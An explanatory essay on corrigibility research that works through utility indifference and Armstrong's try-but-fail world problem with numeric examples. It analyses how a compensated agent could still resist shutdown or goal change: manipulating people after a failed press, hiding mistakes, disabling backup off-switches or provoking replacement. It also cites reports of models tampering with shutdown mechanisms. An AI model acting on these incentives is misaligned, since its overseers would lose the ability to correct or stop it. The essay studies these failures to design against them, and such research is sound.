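# The try-but-fail world problem in utility indifference

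## Changing an agent's goals without giving it a reason to interfere

Utility indifference is a method for changing an artificial agent's goal without giving it a reason to help or hinder the change. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Roughly, the method compensates the agent, in its own units of value, for whatever it would lose when humans replace its goal. Some years later, Armstrong pointed out a flaw in the method, the try-but-fail world problem, which concerns cases where humans try to replace the goal but a freak accident stops them.

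### Why an agent resists a new goal

A utility function gives a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. An agent seldom knows for sure what its action will lead to, so it averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given the action. For an action a and a utility function u, this average is the expected utility:

E[u | a] = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

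An expected utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. Suppose its utility function u counts paperclips. A guaranteed 100 clips then scores 100, while a one-in-four chance of 300 clips, and otherwise none, scores 75, so the agent passes up the gamble. Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that actions which make it more likely have higher expected utility.

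Now suppose the agent's makers decide that it should pursue a different utility function, v. The agent can affect this decision, for example by hiding the clips or locking the door to the server room, and it scores those options with its current function, u. It will usually make fewer clips if it pursues v than if it goes on pursuing u, so it has a reason to keep u. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues including Armstrong, argues that this holds for almost any u. It holds even when the agent knows that its makers meant to give it v all along, because u counts clips and gives no weight to what the makers intended.

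Shutdown is the special case in which v rewards stopping. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, points out that the agent would resist the off-switch even without a survival instinct, because it makes fewer clips when it is off. Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code without changing u doesn't help, because an agent that can edit its own code would work out that the routine reduces future clip production and delete it.

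It is unclear how well this theory describes real AI systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task, cites work by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished job. The theory predicts this behaviour, but the behaviour does not show that the models maximise anything, because a habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, would produce much the same result.

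### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. To get a version of the problem small enough for proofs, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, then observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work (u here) and another that rewards shutting down (v), and they must combine the two into a single function for the agent to maximise. The combination should meet five requirements:

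1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it maximises u.

Nayebi (2026) still uses this list as the definition of corrigibility, but others have shortened it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps the first three requirements and asks that the agent otherwise pursue goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the third, on the grounds that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but the third requirement matters because an agent that cannot reach its own button can still get people to press it,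 for example by behaving alarmingly.

Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious remedies. The first is to penalise behaviour such as deception or blocking the button. They argued that the incentive to deceive would remain, so the agent would look for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. The second is to leave the agent uncertain about its own utility function. Their example is an agent told to maximise the inner satisfaction of humans, which would research whether opiates or stimulants do this better and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The rejection of this second remedy is more disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent unsure of its objective treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be bad,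 and so has a positive reason to keep the switch working. It also cites Carey's reply that this result is fragile, because an agent with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can stay incorrigible.

### Why a plain switch fails

The most obvious way to combine the two functions is to score the agent by u if nobody presses the button and by v if somebody does. This meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second and third depends on how large the values of v are.

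Take an agent that expects to make 100 paperclips if left to work, and suppose the chance of a press is one half. For 10 clips' worth of effort the agent can distract the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. For the same effort it can alarm them, which raises the chance to 0.9. After a press the agent shuts down and collects a fixed amount under v, and clips no longer count. If that amount is 20, leaving the button alone scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, while distracting the programmers scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. The other cases go the same way:

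| Value of shutdown under v | Leave the button alone | Pay 10 clips to prevent a press | Pay 10 clips to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

The agent will give up clips to prevent the press if shutdown is worth sufficiently less than carrying on, and to cause the press if shutdown is worth sufficiently more. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this example the thresholds are 77.5 and 102.5, and the agent gains nothing by interfering when the value of shutdown lies between them. This safe band exists only because interfering uses up clips. If distracting or alarming the programmers used up 1 clip instead of 10, the band would shrink to between 97.75 and 100.25, and as that number falls towards zero, the values of shutdown and carrying on have to match exactly.

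*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results of the 2015 paper follow directly from expected utility maximisation. Thornley's three theorems suggest that the problem is not limited to one clumsy formula, since agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

### Compensation

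The middle row of the table suggests making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. A fixed v won't achieve this, because the value of carrying on changes. If the programmers set v at 100 and a machine then breaks, so that the agent expects only 40 clips, shutdown is worth more than carrying on and the agent will try to get the button pressed. If the agent gets lucky instead and expects 500 clips, it will try to keep the button from being pressed.

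Utility indifference replaces the fixed number with one that depends on the agent's prospects. When the goal changes from u to v, the agent receives extra utility equal to what it could expect under u minus what it can now expect under v. If it expected 100 clips and values shutdown at 20, it receives 80. After the machine breaks, it receives 20. In each case it expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. Adding a constant to v doesn't alter which action scores highest, so after the change the agent acts just as it would if it were maximising v alone.

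In Armstrong's original, cruder illustration, a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of treachery. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first have to deal with the detonator or the person, but an AI that valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection would have no reason to, so the precaution would work. One attraction of the scheme was that people could apply it without understanding u. They would only need to modify u so that the agent was indifferent to the outcome of some random event, such as a quantum measurement, and then arrange for that event to set off the explosives with very high probability.

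*Learning values versus indifference* describes a known drawback of this approach: an indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate the process that changes its goal, but it also has no incentive to preserve it. Soares and colleagues found that their own compensation formula fails the fourth requirement for this reason, because the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. *Forum digest* (2015), a summary of early work on these ideas, notes that their formula differs slightly from Armstrong's. The two formulas calculate what the agent would have had without the change in different ways, and the try-but-fail problem comes from Armstrong's way of calculating it.

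### Wanting, attempting and succeeding

So far "the change" has been a single event. It is really three, and they can come apart.

Humans may *want* the agent to have v, they may *attempt* to give it v by pressing a button or loading new code, and the attempt may *succeed*. People can want a change and never attempt it, perhaps because they cannot reach the button or because the agent has persuaded them that the button is dangerous. Someone can lean on the button by accident and change the goal when nobody wanted to. And a press can fail because the wire behind the button has come loose.

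Writers on the subject have defined their terms using different members of this trio, mostly without saying so. Holtman (2019) defines corrigibility as not resisting any *attempts* by authorised parties to change the agent's utility function. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent observes either a press or no press, so a press cannot fail to register and the model does not distinguish attempt from success. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* is more careful, using separate variables for the humans' intention to press, the force they apply to the button and the button going down.

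The distinction matters because an agent can be indifferent to one of these events but not to the others. The paperclip agent could end up in three worlds. In the first, nobody touches the button and the agent makes its 100 clips. In the second, humans press the button but a rare fault blocks the signal. The agent still has u, but people are now pulling out cables around it, and it makes, say, 60 clips. In the third, the press works and the agent has v plus compensation. If the compensation makes the third world also count for 60, the agent is indifferent to whether an attempt succeeds. It still prefers that no attempt takes place, because any attempt, successful or not, lowers the value it gets from 100 to 60.

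A larger compensatory reward would not fix this. It could raise the third world to 100, equal to the first, but then the agent would care whether attempts succeed. No reward of this kind can close the gap between the first and second worlds, because the agent receives it only when its goal changes, and its goal doesn't change in either of them.

The makers' desire to press the button is a further step removed from the signal between the button and the agent's code. An agent that is indifferent to what happens to that signal may still care a great deal about whether its makers ever become dissatisfied enough to try to press the button. The second and third requirements are about presses, but the worry behind them is largely about manipulation, which affects what people want and what they decide to try.

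### Armstrong's statement of the problem

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) described a difficulty with compensation. It leaves the AI with no preference between a world where humans succeed in replacing its utility function with v and a world where they try but fail. He expected the try-but-fail world to be "somewhat odd", with humans trying again to change the utility, trying to shut the AI down, or panicking that an event of tiny probability had just happened.

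Armstrong instead wanted the agent to be indifferent between worlds in which humans *choose* u and worlds in which they *choose* v. When humans choose u, they are content with the agent and leave it to its work. A try-but-fail world resembles this only in that the agent still has u at the end. But Armstrong added that indifference to the humans' choice permits what he called infinite improbability drives, schemes in which an agent arranges for its goal to change if it has bad luck, so that good luck becomes certain by its own accounting. The rest of the post proposes stratified indifference to avoid both problems. This method weights u and v by what humans would have chosen had the agent taken a default action.

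The try-but-fail problem dates from August 2016 at the latest, although LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, shows the date 23 May 2017, which is probably when it was re-posted. An earlier version, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, went up on 19 August 2016 and opens with the same account of the try-but-fail world, word for word. *Simplified explanation of stratification*, a follow-up to the post, lists a comment on it from 30 August 2016.

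Armstrong gave the problem two short paragraphs before turning to his remedy. He explained why the try-but-fail world is odd but did not work out what an agent would do about it. Such an agent is designed to have nothing to gain or lose from whether an attempt to change its goal succeeds, so the remaining question is what incentives it still has.

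## How compensation makes the failed attempt the standard of comparison

Those incentives come from how Armstrong calculates the compensation, a method he took almost unchanged from his 2010 report. That report is about blowing up an AI rather than giving it a new goal, so this explanation starts with the explosives.

### The detonator and the chance event

Some made-up numbers show what the detonator scheme is supposed to achieve. Suppose the AI scores honest work at 50, a successful takeover at 100, and both a failed takeover and its own destruction at 0. If the explosives don't go off, a takeover succeeds 90% of the time. If the AI also has to overpower the guard, it succeeds only 80% of the time, because a longer plan can go wrong in more ways. With working explosives, attempting a takeover without dealing with the guard scores roughly 0, honest work 50, and overpowering the guard first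 80, so the AI tries to overpower the guard.

Now suppose that being blown up counts for exactly as much as carrying on with the takeover would have. Ignoring the guard then scores 90, which beats 80, so the AI attempts its takeover, leaves the guard alone, and the guard blows it up.

That value is hard to set. Armstrong's 2010 report points out that people could set it by hand only if they knew how highly the AI valued defection, in which case they would set the value of defection to zero or minus infinity instead. Another shortcut is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives two reasons against this: that belief is hard to define in basic terms, and planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

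His solution was to make the AI indifferent to a single random event instead. When someone presses the button, a signal travels along a wire, and the event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers need to define only this event for the AI, which is much easier than defining guards, buttons or shutdowns. The 2010 report calls the event X, with X = 1 if the explosives go off and X = 0 if they don't. X = 0 is therefore the earliest version of the failure event F.

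My made-up guard has no other way of stopping the AI, which is favourable to the scheme.

  

In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post that presents the same idea, one reader argued that the AI would still avoid alarming the guard, who might phone the power plant or have a second button, so it would look cooperative until it could survive every human countermeasure. The reply was that the explosives might indeed make little difference then, but that the AI might first spend time neutralising the other countermeasures, which would at least give people a warning.

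### Grouping worlds by their history

The explosives go off in many worlds and don't in many others, so the designers need a rule for which value to copy to which world. The simplest rule adjusts the value of every explosion world by the same amount, so that their average equals the average of the other worlds. An example in the same comments shows why this fails.

Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that it does or doesn't have a backup copy. It scores survival at 2 either way, and an explosion at 2 if it has a backup and 0 if it doesn't. Explosion worlds then average 1 and the others average 2, so the rule adds 1 to each explosion world to make the averages match. An explosion is now worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. But if the AI finds out that it has no backup, survival is worth 2 and an explosion only 1, so it again has a reason to disarm the explosives.

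Armstrong's rule avoids this by matching worlds within groups. Let E be a set of worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. Let E1 be the worlds in E where the explosives go off and E0 those where they don't. U(E1) is the average of u over E1, weighted by probability, or in other words what the AI could expect if it knew that it was in E1. The rescaled utility of a world is then:

- u, if X never takes place;
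- u, if X takes place and X = 0;
- u − U(E1) + U(E0), if X takes place and X = 1.

In the backup example, the AI with no backup now scores an explosion at 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, and the AI with a backup scores it at 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. Both scores equal the score for survival, and they stay equal to it no matter what the AI learns about backups.

The 2010 report proves that an agent with this rescaled utility ignores the probability of X, so until X it makes the same decisions whether the explosives are nearly certain to go off or nearly certain to fail. This is because worlds in the same group look identical before X, so any evidence the agent gathers before then rules out either the whole group or none of it. The two halves of a remaining group have the same average value, so moving probability from one half to the other doesn't change the group's average.

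However, the theorem covers how X turns out, not whether X takes place, so the AI can still care whether anyone presses the detonator.

The rule is hard to put into practice because humans probably can't sort all possible worlds into groups. The AI would be much better at this, but Armstrong calls delegating the job potentially dangerous. One of his lemmas helps somewhat. Because X is independent of everything before it, the match also holds for several groups taken together, so an AI that can't yet tell two histories apart can treat them as one and separate them later. People with a rough version of the AI's utility function can also use the lemma as a check, since the two sides should match on any set of histories those people can distinguish.

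An AI that rewrites itself is harder to deal with. Armstrong expected it to keep the rescaling unless it had a special reason to drop it, for example if another agent had sworn to blow up AIs that were indifferent in this way. But he did not think it was guaranteed to keep the rescaling, and warned that it might undermine the scheme in other ways, such as by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

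### Why a quantum event

Armstrong's definition of X covers any random event, including a coin toss or the future value of the stock market. But he recommended something like a quantum measurement, in part because its probability stays fixed. The odds on an ordinary coin partly reflect what an observer doesn't know, and an AI that studied the coin closely enough might predict how it would land.

The other reason is that U(E0) is an average over worlds in which the explosives fail, and calculating it involves dividing by their probability. If the AI worked out in advance that the explosives could not fail, it would have to divide zero by zero. The result would then depend on the details of the code, and Armstrong preferred not to add another way for the system to break. He thought that a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

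This is also why the designers shouldn't use a signal that always gets through. According to a footnote in the 2015 paper, they could set the chance of a block to zero, but this might interfere with the AI's calculation of counterfactuals. The failure can be extremely rare, but it should remain possible, because it determines the value of every successful detonation.

### From explosives to a change of goal

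In 2015 Armstrong applied the same adjustment to an agent whose makers send a signal telling it to switch its goal from u to v. As before, a random event has an infinitesimal chance of blocking the signal. He specified that after a block, no later signal of this kind can change the agent's goal.

If the signal gets through, the agent maximises the following from then on, leaving aside constants from any earlier changes:

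v − E[v | T, not F] + E[u | T, F].

The middle term is the agent's expected utility under v now that the change has succeeded. The last term is what its expected utility under u would have been if the signal had been blocked. Their difference, E[u | T, F] − E[v | T, not F], is the compensation. The agent calculates it at the moment of the change, and it stays fixed afterwards. The formula works only if both expectations are finite, so Armstrong required either bounded utility functions or an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

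He proved that such an agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and as a pure v-maximiser after it. One of the lemmas behind this result shows that, before the change, the agent plans for the world in which the signal is blocked and it keeps u. Suppose that the agent can do something worth 5 to u today or something worth 8 to u next week, but not both, and that its makers will almost certainly change its goal tomorrow. An agent that took the coming change into account would settle for the 5. This one waits for the 8, but by next week it is pursuing v, so it does neither.

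The theorem also states that the agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Here the paper switches between two claims. Armstrong set out to make the agent indifferent to whether its makers *send* the signal, but the formula makes it indifferent to whether a signal, once sent, *gets through*. These are equivalent only if the agent does as well under u after a blocked signal as when nobody sends one.

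Armstrong acknowledged in a footnote that the two cases might differ, and suggested social situations with several agents as a likely example. He set the worry aside because others can penalise any agent for its motives, so the difficulty is not specific to this design. That seems too quick, because the people in a try-but-fail world are reacting to a command that didn't work, and the design itself uses that event as the standard for every successful change. He wrote the footnote well over a year before he described the try-but-fail world as a problem.

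A separate weakness is that the agent calculates the compensation from its own estimates. *Double indifference is better indifference*, a forum post on repairing the method, points out that an agent which knows a change is coming has an incentive to rewire the part of itself that makes those estimates. It would collect a larger reward if it could get its later self to overrate u after a failed attempt and underrate v after a successful one. The incentive is limited because the agent will need the same estimates for later decisions, but the post proposes a second layer of compensation to remove it. It also shows that ordinary compensation is enough if the agent's successive estimators are unbiased relative to one another, which roughly means that the agent never expects a later estimate to differ on average from its current one.

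### What a plan is worth

The formula now makes it possible to calculate how the agent values a plan before it knows whether anyone will try to change its goal. Assume that the failure event has probability ε and that the agent can't influence it (an agent that can influence it raises further problems). Three kinds of world contribute to the total:

- With no attempt, the agent keeps u. This contributes P(not T) · E[u | not T].
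- With a failed attempt, the agent also keeps u. This contributes P(T) · ε · E[u | T, F].
- With a successful attempt, the agent gets v plus compensation. On average, v is worth E[v | T, not F], which cancels against the term that the formula subtracts and leaves E[u | T, F]. This contributes P(T) · (1 − ε) · E[u | T, F].

The last two contributions have the same value attached, and ε and 1 − ε add up to 1. The total is therefore

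P(not T) · E[u | not T] + P(T) · E[u | T, F].

Both ε and v have dropped out. The agent counts every attempt, successful or not, at the value of a failed one.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of an attempt under the agent's current plan. The original goal u is worth 10 if nobody makes an attempt and 6 after a failed one, and the new goal v is worth 4 after a successful one. The compensation is 6 − 4 = 2, which raises the value of a successful attempt to 6, the same as a failed one.

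| World | Value to the agent | Probability if ε is one half | Probability if ε is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failed attempt | 6 | 0.15 | 0.0000000003 |
| Successful attempt | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.15 | 0.2999999997 |
| **Value of the plan** | | **8.8** | **8.8** |

Changing v makes no difference either. If v were worth 9 after a successful attempt, the compensation would be −3, the successful attempt would still count for 6, and the plan would still score 8.8.

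Designers can therefore make the change of goal as reliable as they like without giving the agent a reason to resist the signal, which was the attraction of the scheme. But they can't make the try-but-fail world unimportant by making it rare. This agent gives it a weight of 0.3 even though it happens only three times in ten billion.

The probability of failure can still matter indirectly, because the 6 depends on how people behave. If presses failed half the time, people would probably be unsurprised by a failure and look for another way to make the change. If a press had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing and then failed, they might well suspect sabotage. Armstrong describes this effect when he remarks that humans might panic at such an unlikely event. The table leaves it out because it holds the 6 constant.

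### Deleted and stretched probabilities

Benja Fallenstein, one of the authors of *Corrigibility*, described the same result in terms of probabilities. Before the change, the agent behaves like an ordinary u-maximiser that uses the wrong probability distribution. To get this distribution from the correct one, delete all the probability on successful attempts and then stretch the probability on failed attempts until it fills the gap. In symbols, the agent acts as if the probability of a world w were

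q(w) = P(not T) · P(w | not T) + P(T) · P(w | T, F).

In the example with ε at one in a billion, the stretching multiplies the probability of each failed attempt by a billion, which preserves the proportions among them. If people resort to force after one failed attempt in four, the agent plans as if there were a 0.075 chance of a failed attempt followed by force, although the true chance is less than one in ten billion. Worlds with no attempt keep their correct probability of 0.7. By contrast, the formula of Soares and colleagues has no failure event and leaves the agent planning as if nobody will press at all, so the agent can profit from rigged lotteries.

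The distribution q describes how the agent behaves, not what it believes. The agent can correctly predict that the next attempt will succeed, but it gains nothing from acting on that prediction. Armstrong (2017) later called this "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* asked whether changing the AI's beliefs instead would do essentially the same thing, by giving zero probability to every world in which the explosives go off and scaling up the rest. The reply was that this would have the same effect on behaviour, but that making the AI believe impossible things was a problem. An AI that worked out that people had changed its beliefs might try to undo the change, since it would still prefer the explosives to fail.

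The reply also described an AI that only answers questions, where each answer passes through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it. The aim is to stop the AI from manipulating readers through its answers. If designers did this by changing the AI's beliefs, an apparently impossible event would happen, from its point of view, as soon as somebody read an answer, whereas an AI with changed values would still regard that event as likely.

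The direction in which the designers copy the values also matters. Giving failed attempts the value of successful ones would make the agent just as indifferent to the failure event, but, as the 2015 paper notes, the agent would then behave as if the shutdown always worked. In the example, both kinds of attempt would count for 4, and the plan would score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The plain switch gives almost exactly the same score when failures are rare, so the agent would have the plain switch's incentives to prevent or cause a press. Armstrong copied the values from failure to success because he wanted the agent to carry on as if the off-switch did not work.

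### A coin that decides whether the press works

These definitions confused readers, and the clearest restatement is in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*. One commenter suspected that the agent could gain by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever it had bad luck. The reply was that pressing the button only starts a process that might fail, and that the compensation depends on whether that process fails, not on whether the button was pressed.

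Another comment put it more simply. When people press the button, they flip a coin that comes up heads once in a billion times, and they change the agent's goal only if it comes up tails. The agent chooses its plan assuming the coin will come up heads.

The discussion then turns this into a formula. Imagine that the coin has a result even when nobody presses the button, in which case the result has no effect. Heads is the failure event F. Since the coin doesn't influence whether people press, P(T) is the same as P(T | F). And since the coin does nothing without a press, E[u | not T] is the same as E[u | not T, F]. Substituting these into the value of a plan gives

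P(not T | F) · E[u | not T, F] + P(T | F) · E[u | T, F] = E[u | F].

The commenter marks one step as approximate, but keeping the small contribution from failed attempts makes the result exact. The derivation assumes an agent that chooses its plan at the start and learns nothing afterwards. Armstrong's grouping by history extends the derivation to an agent that learns, because the coin's outcome is independent of everything the agent could have observed before the flip.

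The last step replaces E[u | F] with E[u | do(F)]. These can differ because a signal's failure is often evidence of something else, such as a fire in the building or a cut wire. Under do(F), something outside the system sets the result to failure, so the failure is not evidence of a fire or a cut wire. The two expressions are equal for Armstrong's coin because a fair random event has no causes within the system.

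*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* uses a more general form of the same trick. An imaginary three-sided die has one side that jams the button, one that pushes it down, and one that does nothing. The first two sides have equal, tiny chances of coming up. The agent scores outcomes by u if the die jams the button, by v if the die pushes it down, and not at all otherwise. According to the post, the die simulates an outside intervention on the button, and giving nearly all the weight to the jammed side produces a variant of utility indifference.

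In both versions the intervention changes only the mechanism. Setting the coin to heads does not make people any happier with the agent or any less likely to try to press the button. In the example, the agent still plans for a 0.3 chance that somebody presses it, and each time the person finds that it doesn't work.

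## Incentives to manage failed attempts and to change how often humans try

In the running example, the agent expects 10 if nobody tries to change its goal and 6 after a failed attempt. With a 0.3 chance of an attempt, its plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The agent can improve this score by changing what people do after a failed attempt, which would raise the 6. It can also change the 0.3 by making people more or less likely to try. Jessica Taylor described the incentive to influence people's reactions in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, the 2016 post with the three-sided die. She did not discuss the incentive to influence how often people try, but it follows from the same formula.

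### Taylor's die

In Taylor's model, people can press the button only at one fixed time. A die jams the button with tiny probability ε and pushes it down with the same probability, in both cases regardless of any force on the button. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button has gone down, but not how the die landed.

The agent maximises

U = q · J · u + (1 − q) · D · v.

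J equals 1 if the die jams the button and 0 otherwise, and D equals 1 if the die pushes the button down and 0 otherwise. The designers choose the weight q, which is between 0 and 1. The die nearly always does nothing, and in that case U is 0 whatever the agent does.

Even so, this agent obeys the button. If it sees the button is down, it can rule out a jam. The only remaining worlds it cares about are those where the die pushed the button, and there its score depends on v. If the button is up, only u counts, for the same reason. Before the press, the agent maximises a weighted average of u and v, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which goal it will have. It has no reason to press or block the button, because the die overrides any force on the button in every world the agent cares about.

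Because the die acts as an outside intervention on the button, the agent's expected utility is

E[U] = ε · (q · E[u | do(button up)] + (1 − q) · E[v | do(button down)]).

The ε in front multiplies every plan's score equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Taylor sets q to one half for most of her discussion. A q very close to 1 gives a variant of Armstrong's scheme, and a q that matches the actual chance of a press gives a related proposal called factoring out variables. Arbital describes a rule of this last kind by Taylor and Chris Olah. The agent looks for an action that is best given some fixed chance of a press and that also produces that chance. According to the article, such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability of zero or close to it.

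Taylor pointed out two problems with the die. The first is that the agent will accept bad bets, because it treats the button as unrelated to what people intend. She calls the second "preventing resistance" and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky. When people push a jammed button and it doesn't go down, they try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which reduces what the agent can achieve under u. The agent cares about worlds with a jammed button, so it prefers a policy that keeps people from using the bombs. Taylor's example is psychological manipulation.

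Any agent that still had u after a failed shutdown would try to avoid the bombs. This agent also prepares for them in advance, far more than the danger justifies. It can't know beforehand whether the die will jam the button, so if the manipulation has to start before the press, it starts in every world, and nearly all the people it manipulates have a working button.

### What the agent will pay

Taylor gives no figures, but the running example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the agent can make people less likely to use force after a failed press, raising the value of a failed attempt from 6 to 9, but the effort reduces value by 0.5 in every world. The plan now scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 − 0.5 = 9.2, compared with 8.8 without the effort, so the agent makes the effort. It would accept a reduction of up to 0.9 to do so.

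With ε at one in a billion, raising the value of a failed attempt by 3 adds only about one billionth to the agent's true expected u, and the agent gives up 0.5 to get it. In general, the agent overvalues this kind of preparation by a factor of 1/ε. Making the button more reliable doesn't reduce how much the agent will give up for the preparation, but it does make the preparation more likely to be wasted.

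The losses occur in ordinary worlds. Seven times out of ten nobody makes an attempt, and the agent achieves 9.5 instead of 10. In almost all the other cases the press works and the agent switches to v, but the people it has manipulated stay manipulated. If it has hidden copies of itself or disabled a second off-switch, those changes may also remain after its goal changes.

A smaller q weakens the incentive. With q at one half, the preparation raises the u half of the agent's score by 0.4, but the agent must also count its effect on the v half. If the preparation carries the same 0.5 penalty under v, the agent won't prepare. But if v only rewards shutting down, gaining influence over people beforehand may not lower the score under v at all, and the agent will still seek that influence.

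Equal weights also create the reverse problem, which Taylor doesn't mention. The agent cares about worlds in which the die pushes the button down by itself. People in those worlds find that the agent has a goal they didn't choose, and they will probably try to change it back. The agent can score higher under v by making sure they don't. With q close to 1, as in Armstrong's scheme, these worlds have almost no weight.

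### When planning for a rare world is harmless

Taylor traces both of her problems to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability, which leaves it with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's behaviour. But ignoring most of the probability can also work well, as in an example Armstrong gives in his paper with Xavier O'Rourke on indifference methods.

A robot at the door of a concert venue gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. Humans check the ID of a random 1% of the audience, correct any mistakes and penalise the robot for them. These checks and penalties don't deter the robot from cheating, so it gives everybody a wristband and sells more drinks.

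The remedy is to count the bar reward only for customers whose ID a human has checked. These customers always have the right wristband, so the robot gains nothing by handing out false ones. The robot can't tell in advance which customers humans will check, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

Like the agent with the die, this robot plans for a small fraction of cases and ignores the rest. It behaves well because the customers in that fraction are a fair sample of all customers. A random ID check doesn't change customers' ages or make them rush the bar. But people who have just found that their off-switch doesn't work are a very unrepresentative sample.

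The paper's general definition requires the rare event to be independent of the reward that it switches on. A jammed button fails this condition if people respond with bombs, because the jam then lowers u whatever the agent does. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the agent pursues the right reward once the outcome is certain, but it does not cover how the agent treats people before then.

### Making attempts rarer

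Compensation doesn't change the agent's utility in worlds with no attempt, so the agent can still care whether humans try. Armstrong's 2010 report defines indifference only for shifts of probability between two sets of worlds that leave their combined probability unchanged. For successful and failed attempts, that combined probability is the chance of an attempt, so the definition doesn't cover changes to how often humans try.

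The calculations below come from the formula for the value of a plan, not from a published source. Suppose the agent can cut the chance of an attempt from 0.3 to 0.05 by giving up 0.5 utility. Its plan then scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 − 0.5 = 9.3, compared with 8.8 otherwise, so the agent does better by making the cut. Each percentage point off the chance of an attempt is worth 0.04 to the agent, one hundredth of the gap between 10 and 6.

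An agent can make humans try less often to change its goal by doing such good work that nobody wants to, and its makers would welcome that. But the formula rewards it equally for hiding its mistakes or locking the door to the control room, so it will choose whichever method is easiest.

Compensation is also not clearly better than the plain switch, which scores a successful attempt by v alone. When failures are rare, a plain-switch agent's incentive to avert attempts depends on the gap between its scores for no attempt and a successful one. If v is worth 4 after a successful attempt, that gap is 6, and compensation reduces the incentive by a third. But if v is worth 9, the gap is only 1, and compensation makes the incentive four times as strong. In that case, the agent with compensation would pay to keep people away from the button, while the plain-switch agent would leave them alone because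 it scores 9.7 by doing so and 9.45 by paying.

Averting attempts and preparing for failed ones are partly substitutes:

| Plan | Chance of an attempt | Value of a failed attempt, before costs | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Prepare for failed attempts | 0.3 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Avert attempts | 0.05 | 6 | 0.5 | **9.3** |
| Do both | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 8.95 |

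An agent that has made failed attempts nearly harmless to itself has little reason to prevent them. In the extreme case, it makes itself so secure that a failed attempt is worth the full 10. It would then be indifferent to whether anyone tries, and would pass a test that only measures whether it interferes with the button. This resembles the worry in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* about an AI that cooperates until it can survive every human countermeasure.

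One related design seems to avoid the incentive to avert attempts. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post, describes an AI that gives equal weight to the cases where the button is on and off, and predicts that this AI will ignore a hand moving towards the button and switch off only when it sees the button go down. But this agent conditions on the button's state in the ordinary way. If a hand moves towards a working button and the button still ends up off, the person has most likely changed their mind, so the agent has no angry reaction to prevent. In Taylor's and Armstrong's designs, the agent plans for the case where the person presses the button and nothing happens. If people react badly to that, the agent has a reason to stop the hand.

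### Making attempts more common

A failed attempt could also increase u. Suppose people don't notice the failure, believe the agent now has v, and relax their oversight. The agent can then pursue u more freely, which makes a failed attempt worth, say, 14. With a 0.3 chance of an attempt, the plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2. If the agent can raise that chance to 0.9 by giving up 0.5 of u, the score rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 14 − 0.5 = 13.1.

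So the agent provokes people into changing its goal, which it can do without touching the button. Arbital describes an AI that motivates its programmers to press the button as more worrying than one that builds a robotic arm to press it. In this example the provocation must be subtle, because if the agent frightens people badly enough, they will check afterwards whether the press worked, and the agent will lose its advantage.

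Almost every attempt that the agent provokes will succeed, so the main effect of provoking them is that the agent gets replaced. People would then be giving up a goal they might have had good reasons to keep, because of evidence the agent had arranged for them. Presses would also stop being a sign of what people want when the agent isn't influencing them.

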